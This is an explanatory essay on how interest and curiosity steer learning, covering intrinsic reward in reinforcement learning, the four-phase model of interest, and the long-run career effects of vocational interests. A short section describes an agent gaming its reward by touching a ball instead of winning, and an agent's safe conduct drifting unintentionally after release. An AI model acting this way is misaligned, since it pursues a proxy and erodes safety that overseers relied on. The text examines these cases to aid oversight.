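# How Interest and Curiosity Steer What a Learner Studies and Becomes

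## What interest, curiosity and intrinsic reward mean

In interest-led learning, the learner chooses what to study or practise next, rather than a teacher or developer. Psychologists study it in people under the names interest, curiosity and intrinsic motivation. Computer scientists build a version of it into artificial agents by giving them a numerical reward for encountering something new or getting better at something. The two fields share some history and many terms, but they often use the same term for different things.

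In the 1940s, the dominant theory of motivation held that animals act to correct bodily imbalances such as hunger. Harry Harlow and his colleagues then found that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for long periods without food or any other external reward, and in 1950 they used the term "intrinsic motivation" for whatever kept the monkeys at it. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) describes similar results from the same period: monkeys learned actions that let them see other monkeys through a window, and mice learned actions that only produced a click or moved the cage floor. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the use of intrinsic rewards in machine learning to work by Andrew Barto and colleagues in 2004.

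### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent has some information about its situation, called its state, and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a number called a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning changes that rule to increase the total reward. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might get 1 for each load of dirt it collects and 0 the rest of the time, and it has to learn from these rewards which way to turn.

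Since rewards often come late, the agent needs some way of comparing a reward now with a reward later. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The agent then tries to maximise this sum, known as the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and the same reward 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent prefers the shorter route. With γ = 0, the agent would count only the reward from its next step. A learner that has to get through dull practice before any reward arrives therefore needs a γ fairly close to 1.

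The reward for doing what the developers want is the task reward, which most of the literature calls extrinsic reward. Its common weakness is that it may almost never arrive. An agent in a large maze with a single reward at the exit can wander for a very long time without learning anything about which way to go. An intrinsic reward fills the silence. The agent computes it from its own state of learning, for example from how badly it predicted what it has just seen, or from how quickly its predictions are improving. Success at the assigned task does not enter into it. Developers usually add the two together:

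r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

Here β sets how much weight curiosity gets. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give each term its own weight, but only the ratio matters, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. With β = 0, the agent learns from the task reward alone. Developers can also drop the task reward and train the agent only on intrinsic reward, and *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes both arrangements as usual practice.

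Suppose the vacuum cleaner can visit a familiar kitchen, where it earns a task reward of 1 and learns nothing, or an unexplored cellar, where there is no dirt but the first visit earns an intrinsic reward of 0.8. Ignoring discounting, if the intrinsic reward is weighted by β = 0.5, the cellar is worth 0.4 and the machine stays in the kitchen. With β = 2, the cellar is worth 1.6 and the machine goes there instead. After several visits the cellar holds few surprises, its intrinsic reward falls below 0.5, and the kitchen becomes the better choice again. Only the machine's knowledge of the house has changed. Aubret and colleagues use this dependence on experience to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward, which comes from a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on what the agent has experienced there before.

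### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

In psychology, "intrinsic" describes why a person does something. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give the example of children doing homework. One child works hard because he fears what his parents will do if he doesn't, and another because he thinks it will get him the job he dreams of. Only a third child, who enjoys a maths problem as much as a video game, is intrinsically motivated. The second child's reason also comes from his own mind, so "intrinsic" doesn't mean the same as "internal". Similarly, hunger arises inside the body, but a hungry animal searches in order to get food, so Aubret and colleagues class hunger as internal and extrinsic.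 A person can also have both kinds of motive at once, as when a child enjoys the problem and wants the grade.

In machine learning, "intrinsic" describes how a program calculates a reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan tried to connect this use with the psychological one, partly because they thought the psychologists' definition could become circular. They drew on the 1960s psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who had argued that novelty, surprise and complexity all come from comparing one piece of information with another. Oudeyer and Kaplan define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on such comparisons, regardless of what the information means. Surprise qualifies because it is the mismatch between what the agent expected and what it observed, which is calculated the same way for a colour as for a sound. A reward for keeping the battery full does not qualify, because the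 programmer has to know which number stands for energy.

Engineers can turn that definition into code, which makes it very useful, but it leaves out satisfaction, the centre of Ryan and Deci's account. A learning algorithm maximises an intrinsic reward exactly as it maximises a task reward. In that sense, a developer who adds a bonus for surprise is giving the agent an extrinsic reward for finding surprising things. Calling the reward intrinsic is not evidence that the trained agent will or won't keep looking for them after the bonus stops, so researchers have to observe what it does.

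### Interest and curiosity in people

Situational interest is attention and engagement aroused by the present situation, and it may pass when the situation does. A loud chemistry demonstration will arouse it in most of a class. Individual interest is a lasting disposition to return to a particular subject, combined with knowledge of the subject and a sense of its value. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025) call this personal interest in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*. *Interest and effort in learning and performance* notes that individual interest often grows from situational interest through repeated contact. Psychologists divide that growth into phases.

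Even a well-developed interest rises and falls, and it needs a trigger, such as a new piece of information, to become active at a given moment. *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2026) treats these ups and downs as normal. A pupil who ignores a telescope for a month, for example, may still be interested in astronomy. The paper also holds that other people can help an interest develop.

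In people, curiosity is the wish to find something out. Yan and colleagues distinguish it from situational interest. Curiosity starts when a person notices a gap in what she knows, whereas situational interest starts from a feature of the material, such as its novelty. Curiosity aims at a particular answer and fades once she has it, but interest continues past the answer. Not knowing can also be unpleasant, while interest is mostly pleasant. The two affect learning differently as well. According to *On Educating, Curiosity, And Interest Development* (2020), the information search that goes with curiosity may produce only short-term and specific learning. These differences are tendencies, and Yan and colleagues accept that the boundary can be "murky" and that each state often sets off the other.

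In artificial agents, "curiosity" means behaviour driven by an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or learning. This is looser than the human notion, since an agent with a novelty bonus need not be trying to answer any question. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* discusses this difference and suggests that specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of knowledge, might suit some applications better than intrinsic reward does. The vacuum cleaner in the cellar looks more like a person with situational interest, since it is attracted by something new in front of it and the attraction wears off. To resemble a person with an individual interest, it would have to keep returning to one subject *because* of what it had already learned there.

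### Choice, experience and learning

Whether a learner ends up doing that depends on a loop. The learner's choices decide what it experiences, its experiences decide what it learns, and what it learns changes its next choice. Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the agent, which fix its policy, and D for the experience it collects. Each round then has two steps:

D_t comes from acting in the environment with the policy θ_t

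θ_{t+1} = A(θ_t, D_t), where A is the learning algorithm

Because D depends on θ, two agents with slightly different policies visit different states and collect different experience. Their policies may differ more after the update than before it.

Training on a fixed collection of data has no such loop. A program that learns to classify X-rays from labelled examples gets the same next batch of images whether it did well or badly on the last one, because the developers picked the images beforehand. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) calls reinforcement learning an active process because of this difference, and adds that an intrinsic reward removes the need for expert supervision.

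Developers can give a learner varying degrees of control over its training. When they first train a language model on a large body of text, they choose all of the text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions produce its experience, but the developers still set the exercises and decide what counts as a good result. With a self-chosen curriculum, the learner selects or invents its own sequence of exercises, and with an intrinsic reward, it also does part of the scoring. The more control developers give the learner, the less they know in advance about what it will practise.

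The loop can reduce interest or increase it. Exploring the cellar used up its appeal, but learning about a subject often makes people want to learn more. Yan and colleagues point out that a person who knows a subject notices gaps that a novice would miss, which gives them new reasons to go on. If one of two equally able pupils owns a telescope, they could be far apart after ten years of this, or they could still end up in the same occupation. The loop shows only that small early differences can grow, and how much they do has to be measured.

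### Competence, goals and drift

Competence is what a learner can do. A goal is an outcome the learner chooses its actions to bring about, whether or not anyone assigned it. The distinction is clearest in what Murphy calls a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses actions based on the current state and a goal g, given as a separate input. Further training increases the agent's competence by raising its success rate at reaching any given g. Replacing one g with another changes the agent's goal but not its competence.

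Most agents have no explicit record of their overall purpose, so an observer has to infer their goals from what they do. This is harder when an agent is gaining new skills. A household robot that has never opened the medicine cabinet may start opening it the week after it learns to work latches. Its goals may have changed, or it may have been ready to open the cabinet all along but lacked the skill. A fair test would offer the robot choices among things it could do equally well before and after learning to work latches, and check whether its choices changed.

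The reward is not a reliable guide to the goal either. According to a well-known hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by those words. He also gives the example of a football-playing agent whose developers want it to win but reward it for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball over and over and neglect the match. If the rules changed, the trained agent might turn out to be pursuing something other than wins or touches.

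Drift is a lasting change in a learner's goals or safe conduct that happens as it learns and that its developers did not intend. A single odd action is not drift because it does not last, and a new skill is not drift because it is a change in competence. If the footballer chased touches from its first day in use, its developers made a mistake in designing it, but it has not drifted. The definition lists safe conduct separately because it can decay while the goals stay the same. For example, a warehouse robot might slow down near people when it is new but no longer do so after a year of getting faster, even though its only goal is still to deliver parcels.

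### Weights and written memory

A continual learner can drift in this sense after its release, while an agent that stops learning at release can't. It may change through its policy's parameters or through its internal state. In Murphy's general model of an agent, the action depends on both, and the agent updates the internal state as observations come in. For a language-model agent, the parameters are the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the internal state includes the model's current input text.

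Developers can let an agent's weights keep changing, so that each day's experience alters the network, or they can freeze the weights and let the agent keep written notes. An agent normally starts each new episode with a fresh internal state, so a frozen model without notes begins every conversation as the same agent. A frozen model that rereads its notes can carry information from one episode to the next, so it may behave quite differently on day 300 than on day 1 even though its weights haven't changed.

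This matters for oversight. A supervisor can read a notes file, delete a line and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, although a harmless-looking note may have effects that nobody would guess from reading it. A change in the weights is spread across a huge number of values that no one can read in this way, so the practical remedy is to restore an earlier saved copy, which loses what the agent has learned since. A safety test of the model with an empty notes file tests a different agent from the one in use.

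### What a builder or assessor has to decide

The builder first has to decide how much to take from the human case, where interests last for decades and shape whole careers, but where the learner also has a body, teachers and a living to earn. The builder then chooses which signal to reward. The same agent can spend its time very differently depending on whether it is rewarded for surprise, for learning progress (the rate at which errors are falling) or for control over the environment. The builder also has to set β and decide whether it should shrink as the agent becomes good at the task. With a language model, the builder must also decide whether to let it write its own exercises, and who or what will check the answers.

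An assessor often arrives after all this and has to begin by watching the agent, especially when it has no task. It is harder to find out whether curiosity has become a goal, so that the agent would pursue novelty without any reward for it or at the expense of its work. The test for drift comes last, but it requires a record of how the agent behaved before it began choosing its own lessons. That record has to be made early because nobody can create it afterwards.

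## How a person's interest in a subject forms

Most research on how people become interested in a subject builds on a model that Hidi and Renninger published in 2006. They divided the growth of interest into four phases: triggered situational interest, maintained situational interest, emerging individual interest and well-developed individual interest. Few people get through all four in a given subject, because an interest can lapse at almost any point.

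### The four phases

Triggered situational interest begins when something new, surprising or out of place catches a person's attention. Suppose a girl looks through a telescope at what she took for a star and sees Saturn's rings. According to Yan and colleagues, the first feeling need not be pleasant, since confusion or even shock can also set off interest. The girl needs very little knowledge at this point, but she may need another person to point the telescope and explain what she sees. If she never gets a second look, her interest will probably fade.

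Situational interest becomes maintained when a student keeps returning to a subject, perhaps because a teacher runs an astronomy club. Repeated contact helps, but Yan and colleagues think the change depends on her starting to see how the subject relates to her own goals and experience. Challenging tasks that she can still finish also help. She would probably lose interest if the club showed her Saturn every week but gave her nothing to do.

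In the phase of emerging individual interest, a learner looks things up without being asked. She borrows books, spends free time on the subject and asks how and why. Her interest is still fragile, and the first chapter with equations may frustrate her enough to make her stop. She no longer needs anyone to arouse her attention, but she does need someone to help her past particular obstacles.

Once her interest is well developed, she tends to be drawn to difficult work. She sets herself long-term goals, joins other enthusiasts or teaches beginners, and carries on without outside support. Renninger and Hidi (2019), in *Interest Development And Learning*, warn that support which doesn't fit a learner's phase can hold interest back. An open-ended research project might delight the girl at this stage, but she wouldn't have known how to begin one on the night she first saw Saturn.

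In their 2026 restatement of the model, Hidi and Renninger write that what triggers interest varies from person to person, depending on genetics, personal characteristics, other people and the design of the environment. They regard the capacity for interest as universal and physiologically "hardwired", so any typically functioning person can be expected to develop interests. On this view, a pupil who is bored by Saturn has not yet met the right trigger. The view is encouraging for teachers but hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on the wrong trigger or the wrong support.

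Age may also matter. Renninger told a reporter, in ArtsJournal's *‘Find Your Passion’ Is Awful Advice* (2018), that children under 8 will try anything. Between 8 and 12, she said, they begin to compare themselves with their peers and become insecure about activities that others are better at.

### Why one new thing is interesting and another isn't

The four phases do not explain why one surprise interests a pupil and another does not. The psychologist Paul Silvia explains this with appraisals, the quick and often barely conscious judgements that people make about what they encounter. As Dukes (2024) summarises the theory, interest needs only two appraisals. The person judges that the thing is new or complex and that she can cope with it, which for information means that she could come to understand it.

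If she finds something new but doesn't feel able to understand it, she becomes confused. According to *Interest and Confusion Contrasting Theoretical Approaches*, Silvia treats confusion as a signal that something needs to change, perhaps by trying harder, studying in a different way or giving up. A page of orbital mechanics can therefore interest a physics student, confuse the girl with the telescope and bore the professor who wrote it.

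Both judgements shift as a person learns. Easy material stops being new, and material that used to be too hard comes within reach, so a growing interest needs harder and harder material. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) reviews many studies in which people were most curious about things they found neither unknown nor too familiar. It explains this pattern by a drive to make progress in learning, which engineers have also built into artificial agents.

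Curiosity depends on more than novelty and the ability to cope. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) adds two more appraisals, which are how relevant the missing knowledge is and its valence, meaning how good or bad it seems. Hardly anyone is curious about how many bricks there are in a neighbour's wall because the number isn't relevant to them, even though it would be new and easy to find out.

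### Testing the model in the classroom

In *Interest development*, Rotgans and Schmidt (2017) complained that nearly every later paper on interest cited the four-phase model, but very few researchers had tested it. They blamed this partly on the model, because Hidi and Renninger had not specified what triggers situational interest, what it means to maintain it, or whether a phase lasts for weeks or years. Most of the evidence was correlational. For example, one team had found that students with more situational interest during an introductory psychology course tended to choose more psychology courses later, but that result doesn't show how any student's interest changed from week to week.

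To measure the change directly, Rotgans and Schmidt followed 187 ten-year-olds in five classes at a school in Singapore. The pupils had two one-hour lessons a week on the properties of light for four weeks. Each week opened with a puzzle. In the first, friends outside a dark cave argue about whether they need a torch or their eyes will get used to the dark. The pupils wrote down what they knew, what they didn't know and what they needed to find out, then studied on their own.

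Every week the pupils rated seven statements about their individual interest in science on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated their situational interest just before and just after reading the puzzle, and the researchers took the difference as the amount of interest that the puzzle had aroused. They then fitted a growth-curve model, which gives each pupil a starting level and a slope:

individual interest in week t = starting level + slope × t + error, with t = 0, 1, 2, 3

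Pupils' average individual interest rose from 3.28 in the first week to 3.51 in the fourth. It rose faster among pupils whose situational interest increased more in response to the puzzles (a coefficient of 0.10, p = 0.02), as the four-phase model predicts. But in the first week these pupils also tended to have less interest in science (a correlation of −0.20), so some of their extra growth may just have been catching up.

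The second study, with 129 pupils in four classes, had a comparison group. Rotgans and Schmidt randomly assigned two classes to receive the puzzles. In the other two, the teacher introduced the topic by simply stating the same information, such as that nobody can see in a dark cave without a light. Individual interest rose by about 0.03 points a week in the puzzle classes and fell by 0.03 in the others. As in the first study, pupils in the puzzle classes whose interest jumped more also had faster growth in individual interest.

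These are tiny changes on a five-point scale, and four classes are very few to randomise. The puzzle classes were also more interested in science from the start (3.39 against 3.05), and their pupils set their own learning goals, while the teacher set goals for the other pupils. Rotgans and Schmidt point out that they measured the jump in situational interest before anyone set a goal, so the goals can't have caused it. They accept that choosing goals may have raised individual interest in another way.

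The most useful part of the paper may be its argument against the second phase, maintained situational interest. In earlier work, Rotgans and Schmidt had found that situational interest appears when pupils notice that they lack some knowledge and falls once they acquire it. If that's right, nobody can maintain situational interest, and a teacher has to arouse it repeatedly with new problems. Rotgans and Schmidt also doubted whether emerging and well-developed interest are worth separating. Over the four weeks of the study, pupils reported reading more about science outside school, which might be a sign of well-developed interest, but they were no more inclined towards a career in science. The study ended too early to show whether the extra reading would last.

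### Knowledge as a reward

People who know a lot about a subject often want to know more, even though learning might be expected to satisfy their need for knowledge. *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* (Murayama, 2022) explains this by treating knowledge as a reward. A person notices a gap in what she knows, expects that filling it will feel good, and searches for the answer. Finding it feels good, which makes her more likely to search again, much as food makes an animal more likely to return to the place where it ate.

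The last step depends on a comparison between the reward she expected and the reward she felt. In its simplest form, reinforcement-learning theory writes this as:

V_new = V_old + α(R − V_old)

V is the value a learner expects from learning something about the subject, R is the reward she feels, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast she adjusts her expectation. If she expected 2 and felt 5, and α is 0.2, her expectation rises to 2.6. If every later discovery also feels like a 5, her expectation gradually levels off at 5. That would describe a settled liking, such as a fondness for a certain kind of cake. Her interest can keep growing only if the rewards grow too.

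Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, describe how knowledge can increase interest. Someone who knows more about a subject notices gaps that a novice would miss, may see more clearly why the subject matters, and finds the next book easier to understand. Murayama calls this a self-boosting effect. He uses roughly this effect to distinguish interest from the pursuit of food or money, since eating doesn't normally reveal more food in the way that learning reveals more to learn.

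The process can also stall. The answer to a trivia question usually raises no further questions, and finding the way to the station raises few unless the traveller wants to get to know the city. Learning more about a subject can even convince people that it doesn't matter to them. Bardach and Murayama stress that the loop is fragile until a learner has built up some knowledge, so a pupil who never starts cannot discover that she would have enjoyed the subject.

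Brain imaging gives the theory some support. Money and the satisfaction of learning activate overlapping regions, particularly the ventral striatum, which makes it plausible that the two kinds of reward share a mechanism. But the scans cover single sessions, and the self-boosting effect is supposed to work over years.

### How a small lead can grow

In an invented example of such a loop, a learner's interest in astronomy starts at 1.1 and her interest in music at 1.0. In each round, she divides her time in proportion to the squares of the two interests. Her interest in each subject then grows by a percentage equal to that subject's share of her time. In the first round, astronomy gets 1.21/(1.21 + 1.00), or 55 per cent, of her time, so her interest in it grows by 55 per cent, from 1.1 to about 1.7.

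| Round | Interest in astronomy | Interest in music | Time spent on astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 71% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 81% |
| 6 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 90% |
| 7 | 25.7 | 4.8 | 97% |

By round seven she has almost given up music, even though she is nearly five times as interested in it as when she began. Her interest in astronomy has grown faster, and her time is limited.

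Squaring the interests speeds this up but isn't essential. If she divides her time in simple proportion to her interests, astronomy has only 63 per cent of it in round seven but still passes 97 per cent by round 15. The lock-in happens because interest in the subject that gets more of her time grows by a larger *percentage*. If each hour instead added a fixed amount of interest, with her time still divided in simple proportion, both interests would grow by the same percentage and astronomy would stay at 52 per cent.

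Astronomy loses its lead if neither interest can go above 3. Its share rises to 63 per cent in round three, falls to 53 per cent in round four and settles at 50 per cent, because music catches up. Real interests would behave like this if people tended to exhaust a subject, as the studies reviewed by Ten and colleagues might suggest they do when material becomes too familiar. They would behave more like the table if new questions appeared as fast as the learner answered the old ones.

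If a school timetable instead makes the girl spend half her time on each subject, both interests grow by 50 per cent a round and the ratio between them stays the same. Her interest in astronomy will start to grow faster than her interest in music as soon as she can choose for herself. The example also leaves out friends, teachers and chance discoveries, any of which could revive her interest in music.

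Murayama calls this narrowing "selectivity," since nobody can be interested in everything. It can hurt a person's performance on other tasks they still have to do. Bardach and Murayama cite 2019 research by Shin and Grant, who found that employees with one extremely interesting task performed worse on average across their other tasks. In a second study, people who had just worked on a very interesting task did worse at the next one if it was dull.

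### Paying people to be interested

Parents and teachers often try to start or strengthen an interest with rewards. In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the effect of rewards on nursery-school children who liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. When the children could later choose what to do, those who had been promised a certificate spent less time drawing than the others.

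Rewarding people for an activity they already enjoy can make them less interested in it once the rewards stop, which psychologists call the undermining effect. Lepper and his colleagues thought that a child who draws for a certificate comes to see the certificate as her reason for drawing, so she has less reason to draw once it is gone. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan put more weight on control, arguing that people who feel steered by a reward lose the sense that they are acting by choice. A third explanation is that the activity seems worse without a reward because people compare it with the same activity when it was rewarded.

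In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan used a meta-analysis to combine the results of existing experiments. They found that outside rewards reduced intrinsic motivation in many of the conditions they examined. In those conditions, people who were rewarded spent less time on the activity when they were free to stop, and they said it was less interesting. Praise and other positive feedback could have the opposite effect, because people took it as evidence that they were competent.

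Judy Cameron and David Pierce had argued since 1994 that such warnings were exaggerated. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Cameron and her colleagues found that rewards tied to performance either raised intrinsic motivation or had no effect on it. Four years later they reported an experiment in which students showed more interest in a task after earning rewards for their performance over a longer period of learning. Deci and his colleagues criticised Cameron and Pierce's earlier analysis, and the dispute has not been fully resolved.

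Both sides of the argument about rewards, including Deci and Ryan, expect it to help when a pupil learns from a prize that she is good at a subject. She can learn this from a prize for reaching a high standard, but not from one for merely taking part. The effect of a reward also depends on how interested she already is, since a reward can't undermine an interest that she doesn't have. Murayama and Kuhbandner (2011) offered people money for remembering the answers to trivia questions, and the money improved their memory only for the questions they found uninteresting.

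Bardach and Murayama propose that the effect of an outside reward depends on when it is given. It can get an unmotivated pupil to start, and learning may become rewarding for her once she has some knowledge. At that later stage, a conspicuous reward can draw her attention away from the pleasure of learning. Ryan and Deci disagree with part of this. In their theory, people can come to accept an outside reason as their own, but this acceptance never turns into doing the activity for enjoyment.

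The invented learner shows why the timing of a reward could matter so much. If a reward makes her spend 70 per cent of the first round on music, her interest in music overtakes her interest in astronomy, and she becomes a musician without any further reward. The same reward in round six only delays her progress towards astronomy, and she still spends 85 per cent of the next round on it.

There is little direct evidence that real people change in this way, as Bardach and Murayama admit. They cite a study in which people who were paid to exercise continued to exercise more after the payments ended. In another, people who expected a bonus for a task predicted that they would enjoy it less, but then enjoyed it more than people who got no bonus. Another team found contrasting results. For now, it is probably safest to use rewards sparingly with pupils who are already keen, and to worry less about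 using them with pupils who would otherwise never begin.

### Whether interests are found or developed

People's beliefs about interest can also affect whether they persist. In 2018 Paul O'Keefe, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton compared people who think interests are fixed and have to be found with people who think interests develop. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?* describes one of their experiments, in which people who had become interested in black holes then read a difficult article about them. Those who believed in fixed interests were more likely to lose interest, and the difference was largest among readers who found the article hard.

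This fits Silvia's theory well. Someone who expects a true passion to come easily may take a hard page as proof that the subject isn't for her when, like the girl in the third phase, she may only need help with the equations. The experiment was a preregistered replication, as ArtsJournal notes, meaning that the researchers had committed to their hypothesis and methods in advance. But it measured interest shortly after a single article, and most real interests have to last through much more than that.

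O'Keefe and his collaborators have since tried to change the belief. Yale-NUS College's *A growth-mindset intervention boosts interest in math and science* (2023) describes an intervention that presented interests to liberal-arts undergraduates as something people can develop. It raised their interest in mathematics and science, and their grades. A later study, described in Jönköping University's *MMTC Researcher Co-Authors Study on Mindset Intervention to Support Multidisciplinary Education* (2025), followed students on a two-year pre-university programme that had begun to require both science and the arts. Many identified strongly with science and cared little for the arts. They became more interested in the arts after a similar intervention, according to the University of Exeter's *Science students develop interest in arts following brief intervention*. Both studies extend the 2018 work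 to real courses, but O'Keefe's own group ran them, so neither is an independent replication.

*Finding a Fit or Developing It* (2015) reports four studies of how people expect to become passionate about their work. Some thought they had to find the right job, and others thought passion grows with time in a job. The two groups had different priorities and expectations, but either belief could serve people well at work.

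## What interests do to skills and careers over decades

To find out whether an interest shapes someone's working life, psychologists have to measure people's interests in a standard way and then wait, sometimes for decades. Studies that use a single article about black holes or four weeks of lessons on light are too short to show this.

### How psychologists measure interests

E. K. Strong, who published his interest questionnaire in 1927, scored answers by comparing the likes and dislikes of people in one occupation with those of everyone else. Hanna (2018), in *How Accurate Are Interest Inventories?*, imagines that accountants are more likely than other people to say they enjoy playing an instrument. That answer would then count towards the accountant score, even though it has nothing to do with accounting. A teenager who answers most of the questions as accountants do gets a high score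 on the accountant scale.

John Holland started from a theory instead. In 1959 he proposed that both people and jobs fall into six types, and inventories in his tradition contain questions written to suit each type. *Professional and academic pre-qualifications, career preferences and aspirations* gives typical activities for all six:

- Realistic: repairing machines, working with wood or metal
- Investigative: carrying out experiments, solving abstract problems
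- Artistic: drawing, making music, translating
- Social: teaching, advising, caring for others
- Enterprising: running a business, leading, selling
- Conventional: keeping records, compiling statistics

Holland expected people to look for work of their own type, stay in it and be satisfied there. Not everyone accepts his six types. Su, Tay and colleagues propose eight dimensions in *Toward a Dimensional Model of Vocational Interests*, with separate ones for technology, nature and things. Broader categories will generally make people's interests look more constant, since a mechanic who turns from engines to software may have changed interests under one scheme but not under another.

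Inventories also measure only part of the individual interest described in the previous sections. They record what a person says she likes or would like, and she can answer without knowing much about the activity or subject.

### How much interests change

If every pupil in a class loses a little interest in science between ages 12 and 14, the average falls, but their rank order from most to least interested can stay the same. Researchers measure how stable the rank order is with a retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same standing and 0 if scores on the first test don't help predict scores on the second.

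*Vocational Interest Development in Adolescence* (Gfrörer, 2021) reports a 2005 meta-analysis by Low and colleagues that combined 66 studies. The correlation between people's interest scores on a first and second test rose only slightly, from 0.51 at ages 12 to 14 to 0.55 at ages 16 to 18, then jumped to 0.72 at ages 18 to 22 and peaked at 0.77 between 25 and 30. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for some interest has about a 67 per cent chance of being in the top half again at the second test when the correlation is 0.51, and about a 78 per cent chance when it is 0.77. Chance alone would give 50 per cent.

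The jump comes at about the age when people leave school and choose a course or a job. That choice may steady their interests, because a physics student, for example, spends much more time on physics than on theatre. The correlations can't separate this effect from the effect of growing up.

Average interest, by contrast, generally falls in early adolescence and rises again later, as Hoff and colleagues found in another meta-analysis in 2018. Gfrörer found the same fall among 3,876 German pupils between about age 11 and 14, in every type of interest except Social. One explanation is that school becomes more competitive at this age and pupils learn what they are bad at, so they begin to rule things out. If so, a 13-year-old who gives up several interests may just be choosing among them.

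Interests change less in adulthood. Low and colleagues found that they become more stable at college age and stay that way until about 40. In *Developmental Structure of Personality and Interests*, a study of 485 Icelanders between 16 and 24, Hoff, Song and colleagues found that interests were about as stable as personality traits.

### Predicting a career

Hanna's meta-analysis covers 75 years of attempts to predict people's occupations, college subjects and career plans from interest inventories. The inventories predicted these correctly 50.3 per cent of the time. That figure is a little high because many of the studies tested people already in the job or course, whose interests may have adapted to it. When researchers measured interests first and checked the outcome later, the figure was 40.3 per cent, or 46.4 per cent without one very large study. The results also depend heavily on what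 counts as a correct prediction. The figure is 41 per cent if a person's own occupation has to be her highest score, and 71 per cent if she only has to score higher on it than a comparison group does on average.

Random guessing among six equally common types would be right 17 per cent of the time. The types aren't equally common, so Hanna compares the results for occupations with each type's share of American jobs in 2014.

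| Type | Share of US jobs | Correct predictions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 30.3% | 53.9% | 23.6 |
| Investigative | 5.5% | 57.2% | 51.7 |
| Artistic | 1.7% | 40.4% | 38.7 |
| Social | 17.9% | 52.6% | 34.7 |
| Enterprising | 21.9% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| Conventional | 22.7% | 48.1% | 25.4 |

The comparison is rough, since the studies go back to 1939 and their samples didn't mirror the workforce of 2014. Still, the inventories clearly do better than chance, and they do best for scientific work. The table also shows that fewer than one in fifty American jobs is Artistic, which is too few for most people with artistic interests to earn their living that way.

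Interests also predict events outside work. *Vocational interests assessed at the end of high school predict life outcomes* (Stoll, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) followed 3,023 German pupils for ten years after they left school. It tested whether interests improved on predictions from IQ and the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Interests helped to predict seven of nine outcomes, including income, unemployment, marriage and having children. They predicted work and relationship outcomes better than personality did, and health outcomes less well.

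*The predictive validity of vocational interests for life outcomes across adulthood* (Roemer, Nye and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this to people who were between 25 and 67 when they described their interests. Those interests helped predict all 12 outcomes eleven years later, including income, divorce and civic engagement. The links with work were often strongest in mid-career.

Neither study shows that interest made anyone more skilled. A school-leaver who wants to care for people may earn less at 28 than one who wants to run a business, even if both are excellent at their jobs, because the jobs pay differently.

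### Performance at work and in study

*Are you interested?*, a meta-analysis of 74 studies, found a correlation of only 0.14 between a single interest score and job performance. The correlation with performance in training was higher, at 0.26, perhaps because interest matters most while people are still learning. People with more interest were also less inclined to leave (a correlation of −0.19). These figures may be too low, because people who would hate a job seldom take it and so rarely appear in the data.

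A single interest score is a crude measure. A strong interest in selling should help a sales manager more than a laboratory technician, so the match between a person's interests and her work, known as congruence or fit, should matter more. *Vocational Interests and Performance* reviewed 60 studies and found that interests were related to both performance and persistence, at work and in education, and that fit predicted performance better than interest scores alone. The two reviews differed on how much fit adds. *Interest congruence and performance* (2017) examined the question using 92 studies and 1,858 correlations, and found a correlation with performance of 0.32 for fit, compared with 0.16 for interest scores alone.

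A correlation of 0.32 is useful but leaves much unexplained. If fit and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of workers with above-average fit will also perform above average. With a correlation of 0.16, it would be 55 per cent.

The pattern is weaker among students. In *Does interest fit between student and study program lead to better outcomes?*, de Vries, Meeter and Huizinga (2024) combined 23 studies of higher education and found that the fit between students' interests and their program predicted achievement, persistence and satisfaction, but only slightly. The effects were larger in studies that measured fit with a student's full set of interest scores.

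*Interests and Person–Environment Fit* (2017) offers a plausible mechanism in which interest directs and sustains people's effort, so they learn more of what their jobs require. But people also come to like what they do well. In *Fit gets better*, Hanna, Briley and colleagues followed people for 12 years as they moved from education into work, and found that the fit between their interests and their studies or work improved over time. Fit can improve because people change jobs or because their interests change.

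### Dinosaurs and trains

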